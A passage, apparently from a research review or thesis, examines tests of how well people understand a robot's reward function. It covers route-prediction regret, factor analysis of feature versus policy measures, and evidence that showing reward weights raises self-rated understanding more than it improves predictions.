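If almost any belief about the robot's reward function would lead a person to the correct route on a map, choosing that route is weak evidence that they understand the function. Lee proposed two measures of difficulty that account for this.

A test's difficulty depends partly on how much the correct route reveals about the reward function. If only a narrow range of weights would produce a route, seeing it reveals a lot about the weights, and predicting it requires knowing them precisely. Lee measures this range as an area on a sphere whose points represent all possible sets of weights, with a smaller area meaning a harder test.

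The other measure is the share of the person's own likely beliefs that would lead to the correct route. An example with three maps for the delivery robot shows how the two measures differ. The mud weight could be anything from 0 to 10. The third map has two muddy patches, each three squares wide. Avoiding the first takes eight extra steps and avoiding the second takes ten, so the robot goes around the first and through the second.

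| Map | Mud weights that give the right route | Share of weights from 0 to 10 | Share of weights from 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Above 2 | 80% | 100% |
| Fence up | Below 4 | 40% | 25% |
| Two muddy patches | 2.67 to 3.33 | 7% | 8% |

The last column is for a person who has watched the robot on the open map and concluded that the mud weight is at least 2. They will always answer correctly on that map, but they are more likely to get the fenced map wrong than someone who knows nothing about the weight, because they have ruled out the low weights that would have led them to the right answer.

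Lee tested the first measure with 162 people, who found the best route on 89% of the easy maps, 68% of the medium ones and 36% of the hard ones. In the second study, 216 people were tested with the other measure, and the results were similar at 86%, 71% and 40%. In both studies, people were less confident on harder maps.

These differences are large enough to support using either measure to sort maps into levels, but they don't show that the second measure can predict which maps a particular person will find hard. Lee assumed in that study that every participant had learned only whether each feature raised or lowered the reward, and didn't estimate each person's beliefs. There is also no sign that the second measure predicted difficulty better than the first.

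Neither measure accounts for how hard it is to work out the route. In the first study's games, the agent could quit when finishing the task would earn less reward than quitting. Many different weights lead an agent to quit, so these maps scored as easy on the first measure. In pilots, however, people found quitting very hard to predict. Lee suspects that they concentrated on how to finish the task and never considered whether finishing was worthwhile. To predict that the agent will quit, a person also has to find the best route and then compare it with giving up. Lee was careful with such cases when selecting maps and removed the option to quit from later studies.

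The delivery robot's delivery weight is hard to test for the same reason. Even when the robot should stay at home, a person given a pencil and a map will probably draw a route, so a preference query is the better test.

The mix of difficulties in a test can also determine which explanation scores better. In Lee's second study, some participants saw examples chosen to contradict what a learner would probably expect at that point, while others saw examples chosen without considering those expectations. The first group found the best route more often on the hard maps (44% compared with 37%) but less often on the easy maps (83% compared with 90%). When Lee looked at each game separately, both differences were significant only in the skateboard game, so the choice of game matters as well.

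### Planning and slips

On the open map, no mud weight makes the ten-step route best, because the eight-step route is also dry. Someone who draws the ten-step route probably just overlooked the shorter detour. Their regret is 2, twice that of someone who thinks the robot ignores mud.

Planning mistakes like this are common even when people have all the information they need. In Lee's fourth study, one group could see the exact weights beside every test map and still lost the equivalent of about 1.2 steps per map in the delivery game and 1.5 in the skateboard game. These participants had seen no example routes, so some of the loss may come from having less practice. The skateboard game also demands more planning. People can consider each muddy patch in the delivery game as they come to it, but to decide whether to fetch the skateboard, they have to add the distance to it to the distance from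 there to the goal. The alternatives may then differ by less than the equivalent of one step.

Sanneman and colleagues' colour task may have had a similar problem. One page showed which colours were valuable, and participants had to apply that to a separate grid of coloured samples. People with clearer explanations ranked the features better but didn't plan significantly better routes. The extra step may be one reason, and some people with useless explanations also found the best route by guessing.

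Researchers can measure planning skill by giving everyone a few maps for a different robot, with its weights on the screen. If a person does just as badly on those maps, the problem is probably planning rather than a lack of knowledge about the robot being tested. Researchers can also show a control group the tested robot's real weights. That group's regret shows how much regret remains in the study as a whole when people don't have to learn or remember anything.

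Clumsy controls add their own errors. If a person presses the wrong key and then steps back, the robot takes two extra steps and the regret rises by 2, which is again more than ignoring the mud would add. Practice with the controls helps, and so does letting people undo a move and check the whole route before they submit it. These errors are a bigger problem in driving tasks, because a person may know that the car would brake gently and still brake too hard. Having people sketch the path and letting the computer drive would remove some of these errors.

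### Copying and luck

A person can also draw the right route by remembering a similar one. In Lee's first two-part experiment, some participants commented on how they had approached the games. One said the effort lay in "memorising the patterns of each level/stage and matching the optimal movements for them." Two coders classed 25 and 27 of 47 such comments as reasoning about rewards, and only 7 and 9 as imitation. However, the instructions had told everyone that the agent weighed certain features, and the comments were optional, so people who were copying may have had less to say.

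The results also suggest some copying of example routes. In the same experiment, people who had seen only highly informative examples did better on hard maps than people whose examples went from easy to hard (46% compared with 34%). The first group had seen more routes of the kind that hard maps require, so they may have understood the trade-offs better or just had better routes to copy.

To make copying harder, Lee and colleagues choose test maps that look as different as possible from the examples and add visual clutter, such as mud that doesn't affect the best route. For the delivery robot, a mirror image of the open map would be a poor test because a person could flip the route they saw. The map with the fence is better because it looks familiar but has a different answer. Someone who has learned only that the robot goes around mud will send it on the ten-step detour.

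However, maps that look alike can also confuse people. Some of Lee's participants couldn't replay earlier examples and thought they had seen the agent behave differently in the same place. If the difference between two maps is easy to miss, the test partly measures eyesight and memory. The researcher can point out the fence without saying what the robot will do about it.

People will guess the right route more often than the number of possible routes suggests, because they don't choose at random. With the fence up, the robot's best route is also the shortest, so people who don't know about the mud penalty will get it right. Each set of maps should include some where the shortest route is wrong and some where avoiding all mud is wrong.

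### Correcting wrong routes

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* used demonstration tests to compare three ways of practising. Mathematics students often remember more after they explain and correct wrong answers, and the study examined whether the same is true of people learning how a robot behaves.

All 39 participants learned two games, one about delivering a package and one with a skateboard. They watched the same example routes and practised on the same maps. The control group of 14 predicted the robot's route. A second group of 13 also explained their predictions in writing. A third group of 12 saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, then drew and explained a better one. Anyone who drew a wrong route during practice saw it beside the correct one.

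Everyone then took the same test, drawing routes on new maps without having to explain them. Thirty of them took another test 24 to 36 hours later. Both tests were scored on the number of best routes drawn and total regret.

The groups didn't differ significantly in either score on either test. On the first test, the p-values were 0.528 for best routes and 0.695 for regret, and on the second they were 0.873 and 0.927. The abstract nevertheless says that the findings suggest better retention. This refers to the change from the first test to the second. The control group found fewer best routes on the second test, while the other two groups found more. Regret also rose in the control group and fell most among those who had explained their predictions. But these differences weren't significant either (p = 0.590 for best routes and p = 0.234 for regret), and the group with the largest fall in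 regret had shrunk from 13 people to 8.

The results leave open whether correcting wrong routes helps. By the study's own estimate, it would have needed at least 20 people per group, and perhaps as many as 40, to detect effects like those in earlier research. The difficulty of the games may also have hidden differences. People did very well in the delivery game and very badly in the skateboard game, which left little room to improve in the first or get worse in the second. More maps of medium difficulty would have left room for both.

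Written explanations were required this time, so they could also be used to check for copying. Two coders sorted 363 of them and agreed on 78% of the ones they both read. Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 mostly reasoned about rewards and trade-offs, and only 2 mostly referred back to earlier examples. The finding that people who reason about rewards predict routes better than people who copy is therefore based on a copying group of two people.

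## Whether the four tests measure one thing or two

In 2021, Sanneman and Shah proposed adding the test scores to get a feature score and a policy score, each out of 2, and a total out of 4. The total is meaningful only if the tests measure the same thing, or at least if a point on one is worth about as much as a point on another.

Suppose the person who wrote "It wants to deliver the package and takes the shortest way" takes all four tests. They score 0.45 on feature selection, answer six of eight preference queries correctly and draw the muddy route on the open map. The table compares this person with a stranger who has never seen the robot. The stranger writes the same sentence, selects all four listed features, weights them at random, guesses on the preference queries and draws the shortest route.

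| Score | Person | Stranger (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Free response | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Feature selection | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| **Feature score** | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Preference | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Demonstration | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| **Policy score** | 1.67 | 1.42 |
| **Total** | 2.62 | 2.32 |

The person gets 66% of the maximum and the stranger gets 58%, and both seem to predict the robot better than they describe it. Nearly all of the difference in their scores comes from the preference test, where one in seven people who guessed would do at least as well as this person.

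Sanneman and Shah weight the four scores equally because all of them are normalised. But scores on the same scale can vary by very different amounts. On the open map, the three routes score 1.00, 0.92 and 0.83, while preference scores can run from 0 to 1. One more correct preference query adds 0.125 to the total, while drawing the best route instead of the muddy one adds only 0.08. The preference test would therefore affect people's ranking far more. The 2021 demonstration formula can also give scores above 1, so a policy score can exceed its supposed maximum of 2.

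Researchers could give the tests equal spreads by subtracting each test's average from its scores and dividing by its standard deviation. A person's total would then depend on who else took the tests, so totals from different studies still wouldn't be comparable.

### How factor analysis works

*Factor analysis* is a common way to find out whether several tests measure one thing or more. It starts with the correlation between people's scores on each pair of tests, and looks for a small number of unobserved quantities, called *factors*, that could produce those correlations. Here is an invented set of results:

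| | Feature selection | Preference | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free response | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Feature selection | | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Preference | | | 0.30 |

A test's *loading* is how strongly it is related to a factor. If a single factor explained all the correlations, each one would equal the product of its two tests' loadings. The top-left correlation times the bottom-right one would then equal the correlation between free response and preference times the one between feature selection and demonstration, because both would be the product of all four loadings. But the first product is 0.72 × 0.30 = 0.22 and the second is 0.19 × 0.18 = 0.03, so one factor can't explain these results.

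Two factors can account for the scores on the four tests. Free response and feature selection load on the first factor at 0.8 and 0.9, and preference and demonstration load on the second at 0.6 and 0.5. The two factors correlate at 0.4. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in a test's scores that its factor accounts for, which is 81% for feature selection and only 25% for demonstration.

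The calculation doesn't say what the factors are. Researchers have to look at which tests go together and decide what they have in common.

### The 2023 validation study

Sanneman and Shah (2023), in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*, applied factor analysis to four measures after an experiment with people. Sanneman's thesis describes the result as two components of overall reward alignment. *Feature alignment* is how similar a person's features and weights are to the robot's, and *policy alignment* is how similar the resulting policies are. Researchers can use the measures to check what a person has learned about a robot or what a robot has learned about a person.

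One of the validated measures, feature ranking, wasn't among the four tests proposed in 2021, so the result may not hold for all four. Free response scores in particular also depend on the coders and on how readily people write.

The policy measures loaded more weakly than the feature measures. Sanneman and colleagues think this is probably because people must also work out the best behaviour from the reward function. That is plausible, because people often choose bad routes even when they can see the weights.

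Weak loadings lower the correlation between the composite scores. With the invented loadings above and standardised scores, the first factor would account for 84% of the variation in the feature score, but the second would account for only 47% of the variation in the policy score. The other 53% would come from things such as planning mistakes or the choice of maps. Even if both scores measured the same kind of understanding, they would correlate at only about √(0.84 × 0.47) = 0.63, so a modest correlation between them is poor evidence that they measure different things.

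### Why two factors might appear

The two components match the distinction between feature understanding and policy understanding, but the split could have other causes. One is test format, since the feature tests use questions about named features and the policy tests use routes on maps. People who find maps confusing will do badly on both policy tests, which is enough to make those scores correlate. A researcher could check this by asking about behaviour in words: "One route has a muddy square and the other is dry but four steps longer. Which does the robot take?" If scores on such questions correlate with scores on the other policy tests, format is a less likely explanation.

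The factors could also partly reflect which explanation of the robot each person saw. This would happen if a table of weights helped people on both feature tests and example routes helped them on both policy tests.

A third possibility is that the split has little to do with psychology. Wilde and Alonso-Mora's simulations involved no people, yet the closeness of two sets of weights was only weakly related to how much reward the resulting behaviour earned. The delivery robot example shows why. Someone who thinks the mud weight is 1.9 gets the open map wrong, and someone who thinks it is 10 gets the fenced map wrong. Both have a total regret of 1 over the two maps, although their estimates are off by 1.1 and 7. A third person, who thinks the weight is 2.1, is nearly as far from the truth as the first but has no regret. None of them has made a planning mistake, so a person with a single, consistent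 belief about the robot can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora also found that results in one environment often predicted results in another poorly. They measured the share of the possible reward that each set of weights earned in each environment. The average correlation between environments was 0.44 for a navigation task, 0.48 for a driving task and 0.80 for a robot arm serving drinks, with individual cases as low as −0.57. They proved that in the worst case, good behaviour in one environment guarantees nothing about behaviour in another.

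Two people with different wrong beliefs can swap ranks on a policy test when the map changes, which is another reason to expect weak loadings for these tests. It also makes me doubt that policy understanding is the single thing the word "component" suggests. A person's score on one map may be a poor predictor of their score on the next, let alone on a different task.

Anyone repeating the factor analysis should therefore use several maps and several versions of the other tests, and enter each score separately. One score per test would also give only six correlations, while an exploratory analysis with two factors has seven free loadings. A two-factor model could then fit almost any results, so a good fit would be very little evidence for it.

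### Testing the tests with simplified reward maps

A good test of understanding should also give lower scores to people who receive worse explanations. Sanneman and colleagues checked this in 2023 with feature ranking and demonstration, one test from each component. Their explanations were coloured maps that grouped squares into regions and showed one reward value for each region.

They measured the quality of a map by its *distortion*, the average squared error when someone uses the map to predict the true rewards. Suppose four squares are worth 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. A map that pairs the two positive squares and the two negative squares shows values of 0.75 and −0.75. Every prediction is off by 0.25, so the distortion is 0.0625. A map that pairs 1 with −1 and 0.5 with −0.5 shows zero everywhere, and its distortion is 0.625, ten times as high.

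Both maps have the same *complexity*, which is how much the region tells a person about which square they are looking at. Two equal regions carry 1 bit, and eight equal regions would carry 3. To generate good maps, Sanneman and colleagues used the *information bottleneck* method, which looks for the grouping that maximises:

information about the reward − β × complexity

A larger β favours simpler maps. With this method alone, more complex maps would also have been more accurate, so the effects of complexity and accuracy would have been hard to separate. Sanneman and colleagues therefore also made maps for irrelevant quantities, such as a square's horizontal position. These maps divided the grid into vertical strips, and adding strips made them more complex without making them much more useful.

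The grid survey used two grids of 25 squares. In one, the best square was worth +1 and the value fell by 0.33 with each step away from it, down to −1. In the other, the values were random. In the colour survey, people had to choose a path through a grid of coloured samples, and the reward depended on how much blue a colour contained. In one version, the reward increased smoothly with the amount of blue. The other version gave scrambled values to eight ranges of blue, so two nearly identical colours could be worth 0.5 and −0.5.

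Fifty-one people took the grid survey and 47 took the colour survey. Sanneman and colleagues excluded six from the first and two from the second for failed attention checks or incomplete answers, which left 45 in each. Each person saw one map for each of the survey's two reward functions. There were 15 possible maps per reward function, so on average only three people saw each one.

The table shows how the scores correlated with distortion. A negative number means that people scored lower when their map was less accurate.

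| Reward function | Feature ranking | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, random values | −0.83 | −0.68 |
| Grid, values falling with distance | −0.97 | −0.63 |
| Colours, smooth values | −0.47 | Not significant |
| Colours, scrambled values | −0.40 | Not significant |

All the numbers in the table are statistically significant. The paper reports p < 0.001 for each, but with 45 people a correlation of −0.40 would normally give a p-value of about 0.006.

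The correlation of −0.97 between map distortion and ranking scores on the grids looks almost too strong. The order of people's scores can be predicted almost entirely from how distorted their maps were, which leaves little room for differences in understanding. This is probably because the map stayed on the page. Someone whose map had only one region could do no better than rank every square equally, and if ties produce no ranking, they would score 0 however carefully they read the map. A program that copied the values from each map would also score lower on worse maps, so part of the correlation comes from the scoring and would appear without any human understanding.

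Demonstration scores fell faster than ranking scores as distortion increased, but less consistently from person to person, so their correlations with distortion were weaker. When Sanneman and colleagues combined the two grids and allowed for differences between individuals, an increase of 0.1 in distortion lowered the ranking score by about 0.09 and the demonstration score by about 0.22.

The same analysis gives a reason to doubt equal weights. For a map with no distortion, the fitted lines predict a ranking score of 0.35 and a demonstration score of 1.02, slightly above the maximum of 1. These predictions are rough, because the relationship may not be a straight line. Still, a score of 0.35 is about what the lines predict for ranking and far below what they predict for demonstration, yet with equal weights it would add the same amount to a person's total on either test.

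People also reported a higher workload with more complex maps. This correlation was significant on its own only for the random grid (0.53), but it was significant in both surveys when the two reward functions were combined.

### Why the colour routes were different

Sanneman and colleagues attribute the lack of a link between distortion and routes in the colour survey to lucky guessing, or to the extra step of applying a colour chart to a separate grid of samples. The grid survey didn't have this step, because its map showed the value of each square on the route.

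I find the extra step a more convincing explanation than guessing, because only the colour survey had the extra step, while people could guess in both surveys. Both surveys required a shortest path covering nine squares. There are 70 such paths between opposite corners of a five-by-five grid, so random guessing would rarely find a single best path. Guessing could still explain the difference if the colour grid had several equally good paths, or if most of its paths scored well.

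The study may also have been too small to detect a link. In the combined colour data, the demonstration score still fell as distortion rose, with a slope of −1.11 (p = 0.12). The 95% confidence interval is roughly −2.5 to 0.3, which includes both zero and the slope of −2.19 from the grids. The slopes are only loosely comparable because distortion isn't on quite the same scale in the two surveys, but the colour results don't rule out a link.

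If the extra step is the reason, the demonstration test measured how easily people could use the display as well as what they knew about the rewards. A researcher who wants to measure only what people know about the rewards should present the explanation and the test in the same form for everyone, or check separately that people can read values off the chart.

### From test scores to working with a robot

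These surveys don't confirm the two components found by factor analysis. They used only one test for each component, and Sanneman and colleagues compared each score with distortion but didn't report the correlation between the two scores. The surveys do show that both tests can detect a worse explanation in a small grid task, and that feature ranking can also do so with colours.

That evidence is useful for comparing explanations on a screen, but much weaker for a yard manager deciding whether a new supervisor is ready to work with the delivery robot. Nobody in these surveys worked with a robot, and the explanation remained visible throughout. To show that the scores matter on the job, researchers would have to test supervisors first and then record, for example, how often they stop the robot when it is doing the right thing. Feature scores might predict some decisions and policy scores others,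 or a few questions about the particular yard might predict decisions better than either.

No independent team appears to have repeated the factor analysis by December 2026. Researchers have kept using related tests, but mostly one kind at a time. Lee and colleagues scored people's predicted routes by regret, and reported that regret fell by 43% when the teaching adapted to each learner. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* also used regret on unseen maps. Towers and colleagues had people identify an agent's goal from a list. None of these studies scored the same people on separate feature and policy tests, so they can't show whether those scores form two components.

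The older strategy game study by Anderson and colleagues comes closer because it scored both descriptions and predictions from the same people. In one group, gaming experience was more closely related to description scores than to prediction scores, but that may just reflect vocabulary.

The term "reward alignment" can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Muslimani and colleagues use it for how well a reward function matches a person's ranking of trajectories, so their results don't validate Sanneman and Shah's measures. They did, however, test whether their coefficient helped people choose between reward functions. People picked the one that led to better behaviour 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% when they also saw the coefficient. The four tests of understanding still lack a comparable check against a practical outcome.

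In a study with a real robot arm, Merker and colleagues trained a reward function on each participant's demonstrations, combined with a fixed set of earlier ones, and measured how much true reward the robot's chosen trajectories then earned. This measures how useful the person's teaching was, which also depends on how well the robot learns. If participants in a similar study first took a feature ranking test and a demonstration test, researchers could see whether either score predicts who teaches the robot well.

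## When the tests and people's own ratings disagree

Suppose the yard manager has to train a new supervisor and has a sheet listing the delivery robot's weights: 20 for delivery, −3 for mud and −1 for each step. Handing over the sheet takes a minute, while showing the supervisor enough routes to work out the weights takes much longer. Whether the sheet is enough depends on what the manager measures. The supervisor could use it to answer any question about the weights and would probably say she understands the robot, but she might still predict the wrong route.

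### Features or behaviour

The sheet is one of several kinds of reward explanation that Sanneman and Shah set out to compare. Some describe features, by listing every weight, listing only a *subset* of the weights, or using an *abstraction*, which groups related features and gives each group one weight. Others show behaviour, either as a few example routes or as a *policy summary*, a set of examples that an algorithm picks to represent what the robot generally does.

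Subsets and abstractions are easier to remember than a full list, but they leave out information. Suppose another robot loses 5 points for a square of mud, 3 for gravel, 1 for wet grass and 1 for each step. An abstraction might be "the robot loses 3 points for bad ground". Suppose someone uses it to predict whether the robot will go around one square of each kind, first when the detour adds two steps and then when it adds four. They get four of the six cases right, but wrongly predict that the robot will avoid wet grass when the detour is short and cross mud when the detour is long.

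A subset with only the mud and step weights does slightly better here, getting five of the six cases right. But if the penalty were 3 points for all three kinds of ground, the abstraction would get all six right and the subset only four.

### Evidence for showing the weights

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared a broad range of these explanations on reward functions with different numbers of features. Direct information about the reward worked well whether there were few features or many. Among the other explanations, abstractions supported understanding best.

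However, people reported a higher workload when they received all or nearly all of the reward information. When the reward had many features, abstractions were associated with a lower workload and better ratings. Sanneman found the same trade-off across a wider series of experiments, some of which varied how many tasks people did at once or how many robots shared the work. Sanneman also found that an abstraction has to suit the task, the situation and the user.

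Three weights are unlikely to overload anyone, so on this evidence the manager can hand over the sheet.

### Teaching through examples and tests

Lee tried to teach reward functions through behaviour instead. In an online study, 206 people learned the delivery and skateboard games. They knew which features counted and had to work out the weights from how the agent played. There were three ways of learning:

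- *Examples only*: people watched a set of routes that the researchers had chosen in advance.
- *Examples and tests*: after each lesson, people also predicted routes on new maps, and saw the correct route if they were wrong.
- *Interactive teaching*: after a wrong answer, people also got another example and a new test. If they failed that too, they kept getting tests with feedback until they answered one correctly.

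A lesson about the delivery robot might use the open map and the map with the fence, which together show that the mud weight is between 2 and 4. In interactive teaching, a program estimates which weights the learner might believe are correct, updates this estimate after every example and answer, and uses it to choose further examples and tests that target the learner's latest mistake.

Lee kept the median number of examples and tests the same for all three groups, at 11 for the delivery game and 22 for the skateboard game. Everyone then predicted the agent's routes on six new maps per game. The analysis covered 68 people per group, after Lee dropped two members of the interactive group. One passed every practice test and so never received the extra help, and the other needed an unusually large number of attempts.

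Average regret was 0.42 with examples only, 0.29 with examples and tests, and 0.24 with interactive teaching. The only significant difference was between examples only and interactive teaching (p = 0.027), and it came mainly from the skateboard game. That difference is a 43% reduction in regret, but the figure depends on how the two games are combined. A wasted step adds far more regret in the skateboard game, so that game dominates the average. Counted in steps, the reduction is about 35%.

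At the end of each game, Lee also asked people to guess the weights, then checked whether they had the signs right:

| Teaching | Signs right, delivery | Signs right, skateboard |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 34 of 66 | 36 of 66 |
| Examples and tests | 37 of 68 | 34 of 66 |
| Interactive teaching | 40 of 68 | 37 of 68 |

Overall, 218 of 402 answers (54%) were right, which is probably well above chance. Each person counts once per game, and each game has three weights, so a correct answer presumably required all three signs to be right. Someone guessing would manage that one time in eight, or one time in four if they assumed that steps lose points. A person who gets each sign right 81% of the time would get all three right about 54% of the time.

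Even so, nearly half the answers were at least partly wrong after a full teaching session, and Lee had expected fewer errors. Some of the errors may come from the way the game defines its features. In the skateboard game, every step loses 1 point and moving with the skateboard adds 0.825, so a step with the skateboard loses 0.175 in total. A person who gives the skateboard a negative weight may be describing that total. An earlier version of the game gave each kind of move its own penalty, and Lee had the impression that people found the signs of those weights even harder to get right. The same behaviour can fit either version, so example routes alone could not show people which one the designer intended.

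The interactive group predicted routes fairly well in the delivery game, losing about three-quarters of a step per map, even though 28 of its 68 members had the signs wrong. Lee takes this as further evidence that people don't work backwards from behaviour to weights as an algorithm would, and that in the harder game they may have copied routes instead.

### Wrong routes with the weights on the screen

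The 2022 result made Lee wonder whether showing people the weights would work better than teaching them interactively. A follow-up study with 204 people compared interactive teaching with two alternatives. One group read a page that showed the weights as a bar chart and as numbers, then went straight to the test. Another group saw the weights and also received the interactive teaching. For both groups, the weights stayed on every page, including the test maps, so nobody had to remember them.

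Before the test, people answered the question "Do you feel that you now understand the game strategy?" on a scale from 1 to 5. The next table combines the results of both studies.

| Explanation | Regret, delivery | Regret, skateboard | Self-rating, delivery | Self-rating, skateboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 0.21 | 0.62 | 3.81 | 3.59 |
| Examples and tests | 0.16 | 0.41 | 3.88 | 3.15 |
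| Interactive teaching | 0.16 | 0.33 | 4.01 | 3.29 |
| Weights only | 0.25 | 1.07 | 4.15 | 4.28 |
| Weights and interactive teaching | 0.12 | 0.32 | 4.35 | 4.03 |

People who saw only the weights had the highest regret in both games. Their regret averaged 0.66 across the games, compared with 0.24 for people who had only the interactive teaching and 0.22 for people who had both. Yet they rated their understanding at 4.21, about the same as people who had both (4.19) and well above people who had only the teaching (3.65).

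Seeing the weights raised people's ratings of their own understanding, while interactive teaching improved their predictions. People who got both rated their understanding 0.54 higher than people who got only the teaching, with almost the same regret. Their regret was two-thirds lower than that of people who got only the weights, though the two groups' ratings were almost the same.

People probably predicted badly because they couldn't turn the weights into a plan. They can't have forgotten the weights, which were on the screen. For example, on a grid of six squares by four with the skateboard game's weights, the agent might start in one corner, with the goal five steps away along the long side and the skateboard three steps away along the short side. It loses 5 points if it goes straight to the goal. If it fetches the skateboard first, it loses 3 points on the way there and 0.175 on each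 of the remaining eight steps, or 4.4 in total. The agent therefore takes an 11-step trip instead of a 5-step one. Anyone who can see the weights can check this sum, but only if it occurs to them that a trip more than twice as long might be better.

Lee cites a 2021 study of a task that needs no planning. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people the full details of a model that predicted apartment prices from a weighted sum of eight features. These people were worse at working out the model's predictions than people in the other main groups, including those who had a two-feature version. The researchers suspected information overload. Lee's games have only three weights, so overload seems unlikely there, and planning is a better explanation for the results.

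Lack of practice is harder to rule out. The people who saw only the weights had never watched the agent play or predicted a route in that game before the test. Some asked for that, and one suggested "an example puzzle with optimal moves demonstrated." The study can't show how much of the benefit of teaching came from learning about this agent's trade-offs and how much from learning to plan in this kind of game. Giving the weights-only group some practice with a different agent would have helped separate the two.

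How the groups were formed is also somewhat unclear. Lee's tables list the interactive group once for both studies, with the same averages, so the same 68 people appear to have been counted in both. But the gap is equally large between the weights alone and the weights with teaching, a comparison that doesn't involve that group.

The size of the gap depends on the game. In the delivery game, people with only the weights lost about half a step more per map than people with interactive teaching, though the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.08). In the skateboard game, they lost about one step more. A supervisor whose robot only has to go around mud might manage quite well with the weights alone.

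### Why the 2022 result was different

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies differed in their measures, their rival explanations and their tasks.

According to Lee, the 2022 experiments used all four kinds of test. A list of weights contains most of the answers to the two feature tests, but Lee's comparison relied on demonstration tests, where people still have to work out the answer.

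Suppose one supervisor studies the sheet of weights and scores 1.0 on each of two feature tests and 0.5 on each of two behaviour tests. Another watches examples and scores 0.6 on each feature test and 0.8 on each behaviour test. The first supervisor has the higher total, 3.0 to 2.8, but is worse at predicting what the robot will do. The more a comparison relies on feature tests, the better studying the weights will look.

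The weights were also compared with a weaker alternative in 2022. One of the behaviour-based explanations was a policy summary made with Highlights, a method that picks situations where the robot's best move is worth much more than its worst. For example, the delivery robot might be standing beside a muddy square that it has no reason to enter. If it stepped in and out again, it would lose 5 points, 3 for the mud and 2 for the steps. This example shows that the robot avoids mud when it can, but not whether it would walk four extra steps to do so. To learn that, people need to see close decisions such as the one on the map with the fence, where the two routes differ by only 1 point. Highlights will tend to skip these decisions because it looks for large differences.

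Lee chose examples that do show these trade-offs. Even the group that only watched examples had lower regret (0.42) than the group that only saw the weights (0.66). The groups were in different studies and Lee doesn't report a statistical test comparing them, but the difference suggests that well-chosen examples can work better than showing the weights, without any tests or feedback for the learner.

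Lee's own explanation is that weights alone may become less useful as a task gets more complex, which would fit the larger gap in the skateboard game. The 2022 experiments defined complexity as the number of features. Both of Lee's games have three features, so they are equally complex by that definition, but the skateboard game requires people to plan further ahead. More planning makes the weights harder to use even though the list is no longer. The 2022 finding that weights work at every level of complexity is therefore weak evidence about tasks that need a lot of planning.

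Differences in measures and planning probably matter most, because together they also explain a result within Lee's study. People could read the weights easily but still produced bad routes, mainly in the game that required more planning. An experiment that gave everyone both feature tests and demonstration tests, in both games, would show whether this explanation is right.

### What a rating of understanding measures

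The high ratings from people who saw only the weights may not be due entirely to overconfidence. These people did know what the agent valued, so 4.21 out of 5 is a reasonable answer if they thought the question was about that. But the question was about the "game strategy", which is closer to what the agent does than to what it values.

They also had little reason to doubt themselves, because they gave their rating after reading one page and before trying to predict anything in that game. Every group that had watched the agent play rated their own understanding lower for the skateboard game than for the delivery game, while the group that saw only the weights rated theirs slightly higher. Tests may have lowered people's opinion of their own understanding even as they learned. In the skateboard game, people who had interactive teaching rated themselves below people who only watched examples,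 despite having about half the regret. One person in the interactive group said, "Each time I thought I understood the best strategy I was proved wrong." However, ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups in that study.

Lee suspects that people would have given different ratings after the test. A study with a different kind of task is consistent with that suspicion. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) gave 286 people advice from a virtual agent as they answered multiple-choice questions about short paragraphs. Depending on their group, people saw either no explanation for the advice or one of seven kinds, such as a decision tree or a description of what would have changed the answer. At the end, they filled in a questionnaire about how explainable the agent was.

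In this study, higher ratings were associated with better performance (p = 0.01). But people saw the correct answer and their running score after every question, before they filled in the questionnaire, so those who had scored well might have rated the agent as easy to understand for that reason alone. Performance also meant answering the questions correctly with the agent's help, which doesn't require predicting what the agent will do. The evidence linking ratings to trust and to the agent's perceived social competence was stronger (p < 0.0001 for both), so the questionnaire may partly measure how much people liked working with the agent. Silva and colleagues didn't set out to test causation, and they present the questionnaire as a proposal that needs further validation.

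People's preferences can be just as misleading. In the experiment by Merker and colleagues, 12 people taught a robot arm under three conditions. On average, the robot's reward function improved only when the robot named the features it was unsure about. Yet five people preferred that condition, five preferred watching the robot move, and two preferred no guidance. Twelve people are too few to establish what most users would prefer, but a researcher who relied on their votes would have missed that naming the features worked better than showing the robot's movements.

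### What ratings are still good for

Workload is the clearest example of something that is easiest to measure by asking people. Sanneman and colleagues used the NASA Task Load Index, a widely used set of six questions about how demanding a task was. Researchers can also estimate workload from how well people do on a second task, or from heart rate, skin measurements and eye movements, but the physical measures are more intrusive and hard to use outside a laboratory. Tests of understanding can't replace these measures, because an explanation that people understand perfectly may still take too much effort to be useful to a supervisor who has three other robots to watch.

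Ratings can also expose problems with the teaching that regret doesn't show. In the skateboard game, people who got tests and feedback but no further examples had lower regret than people who only watched examples, but they rated the teaching as less usable (2.64 compared with 3.21 out of 5). Several commented that they wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion, which may explain the lower rating.

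Using usability ratings to decide how long people keep learning is risky. People who saw only the weights gave the highest usability ratings, at 3.76 compared with 3.25 for interactive teaching. Lee warns that people who already think they understand may stop too early. A supervisor free to choose would probably read the weights, feel ready and skip the examples.

Asking people how sure they are of a particular answer works better than asking whether they understand. In Lee's earlier studies, people were less confident on the maps they more often got wrong. Confidence also matters because it can affect how people act. If two supervisors each predict half of the robot's routes correctly, the one who is less sure of her answers is probably more likely to check before overriding the robot.

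## Testing understanding while the robot is still learning

In value alignment, a robot infers its reward function from a person, and its estimate of the weights can change after every lesson. The ground truth for a test of the person's understanding is therefore the robot's current estimate. The person may mistakenly describe the reward function she is trying to teach instead.

### A ground truth that moves

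Suppose the yard manager is teaching a new delivery robot the weights she wants: 20 for delivery, −3 for mud and −1 for each step. The robot has learned the delivery and step weights but still gives equal probability to mud penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 7. Because the reward is linear, the robot maximises its expected reward by planning with the average penalty, 2.75.

In her first lesson about mud, the manager shows the robot the eight-step dry route on the open map. This rules out penalties of 0 and 1, which would make the muddy route better. In her second, she puts up the fence and shows the robot the muddy route, which rules out a penalty of 7.

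| Time | Penalties still possible | Average | Robot's route with the fence up |
|---|---|---|---|
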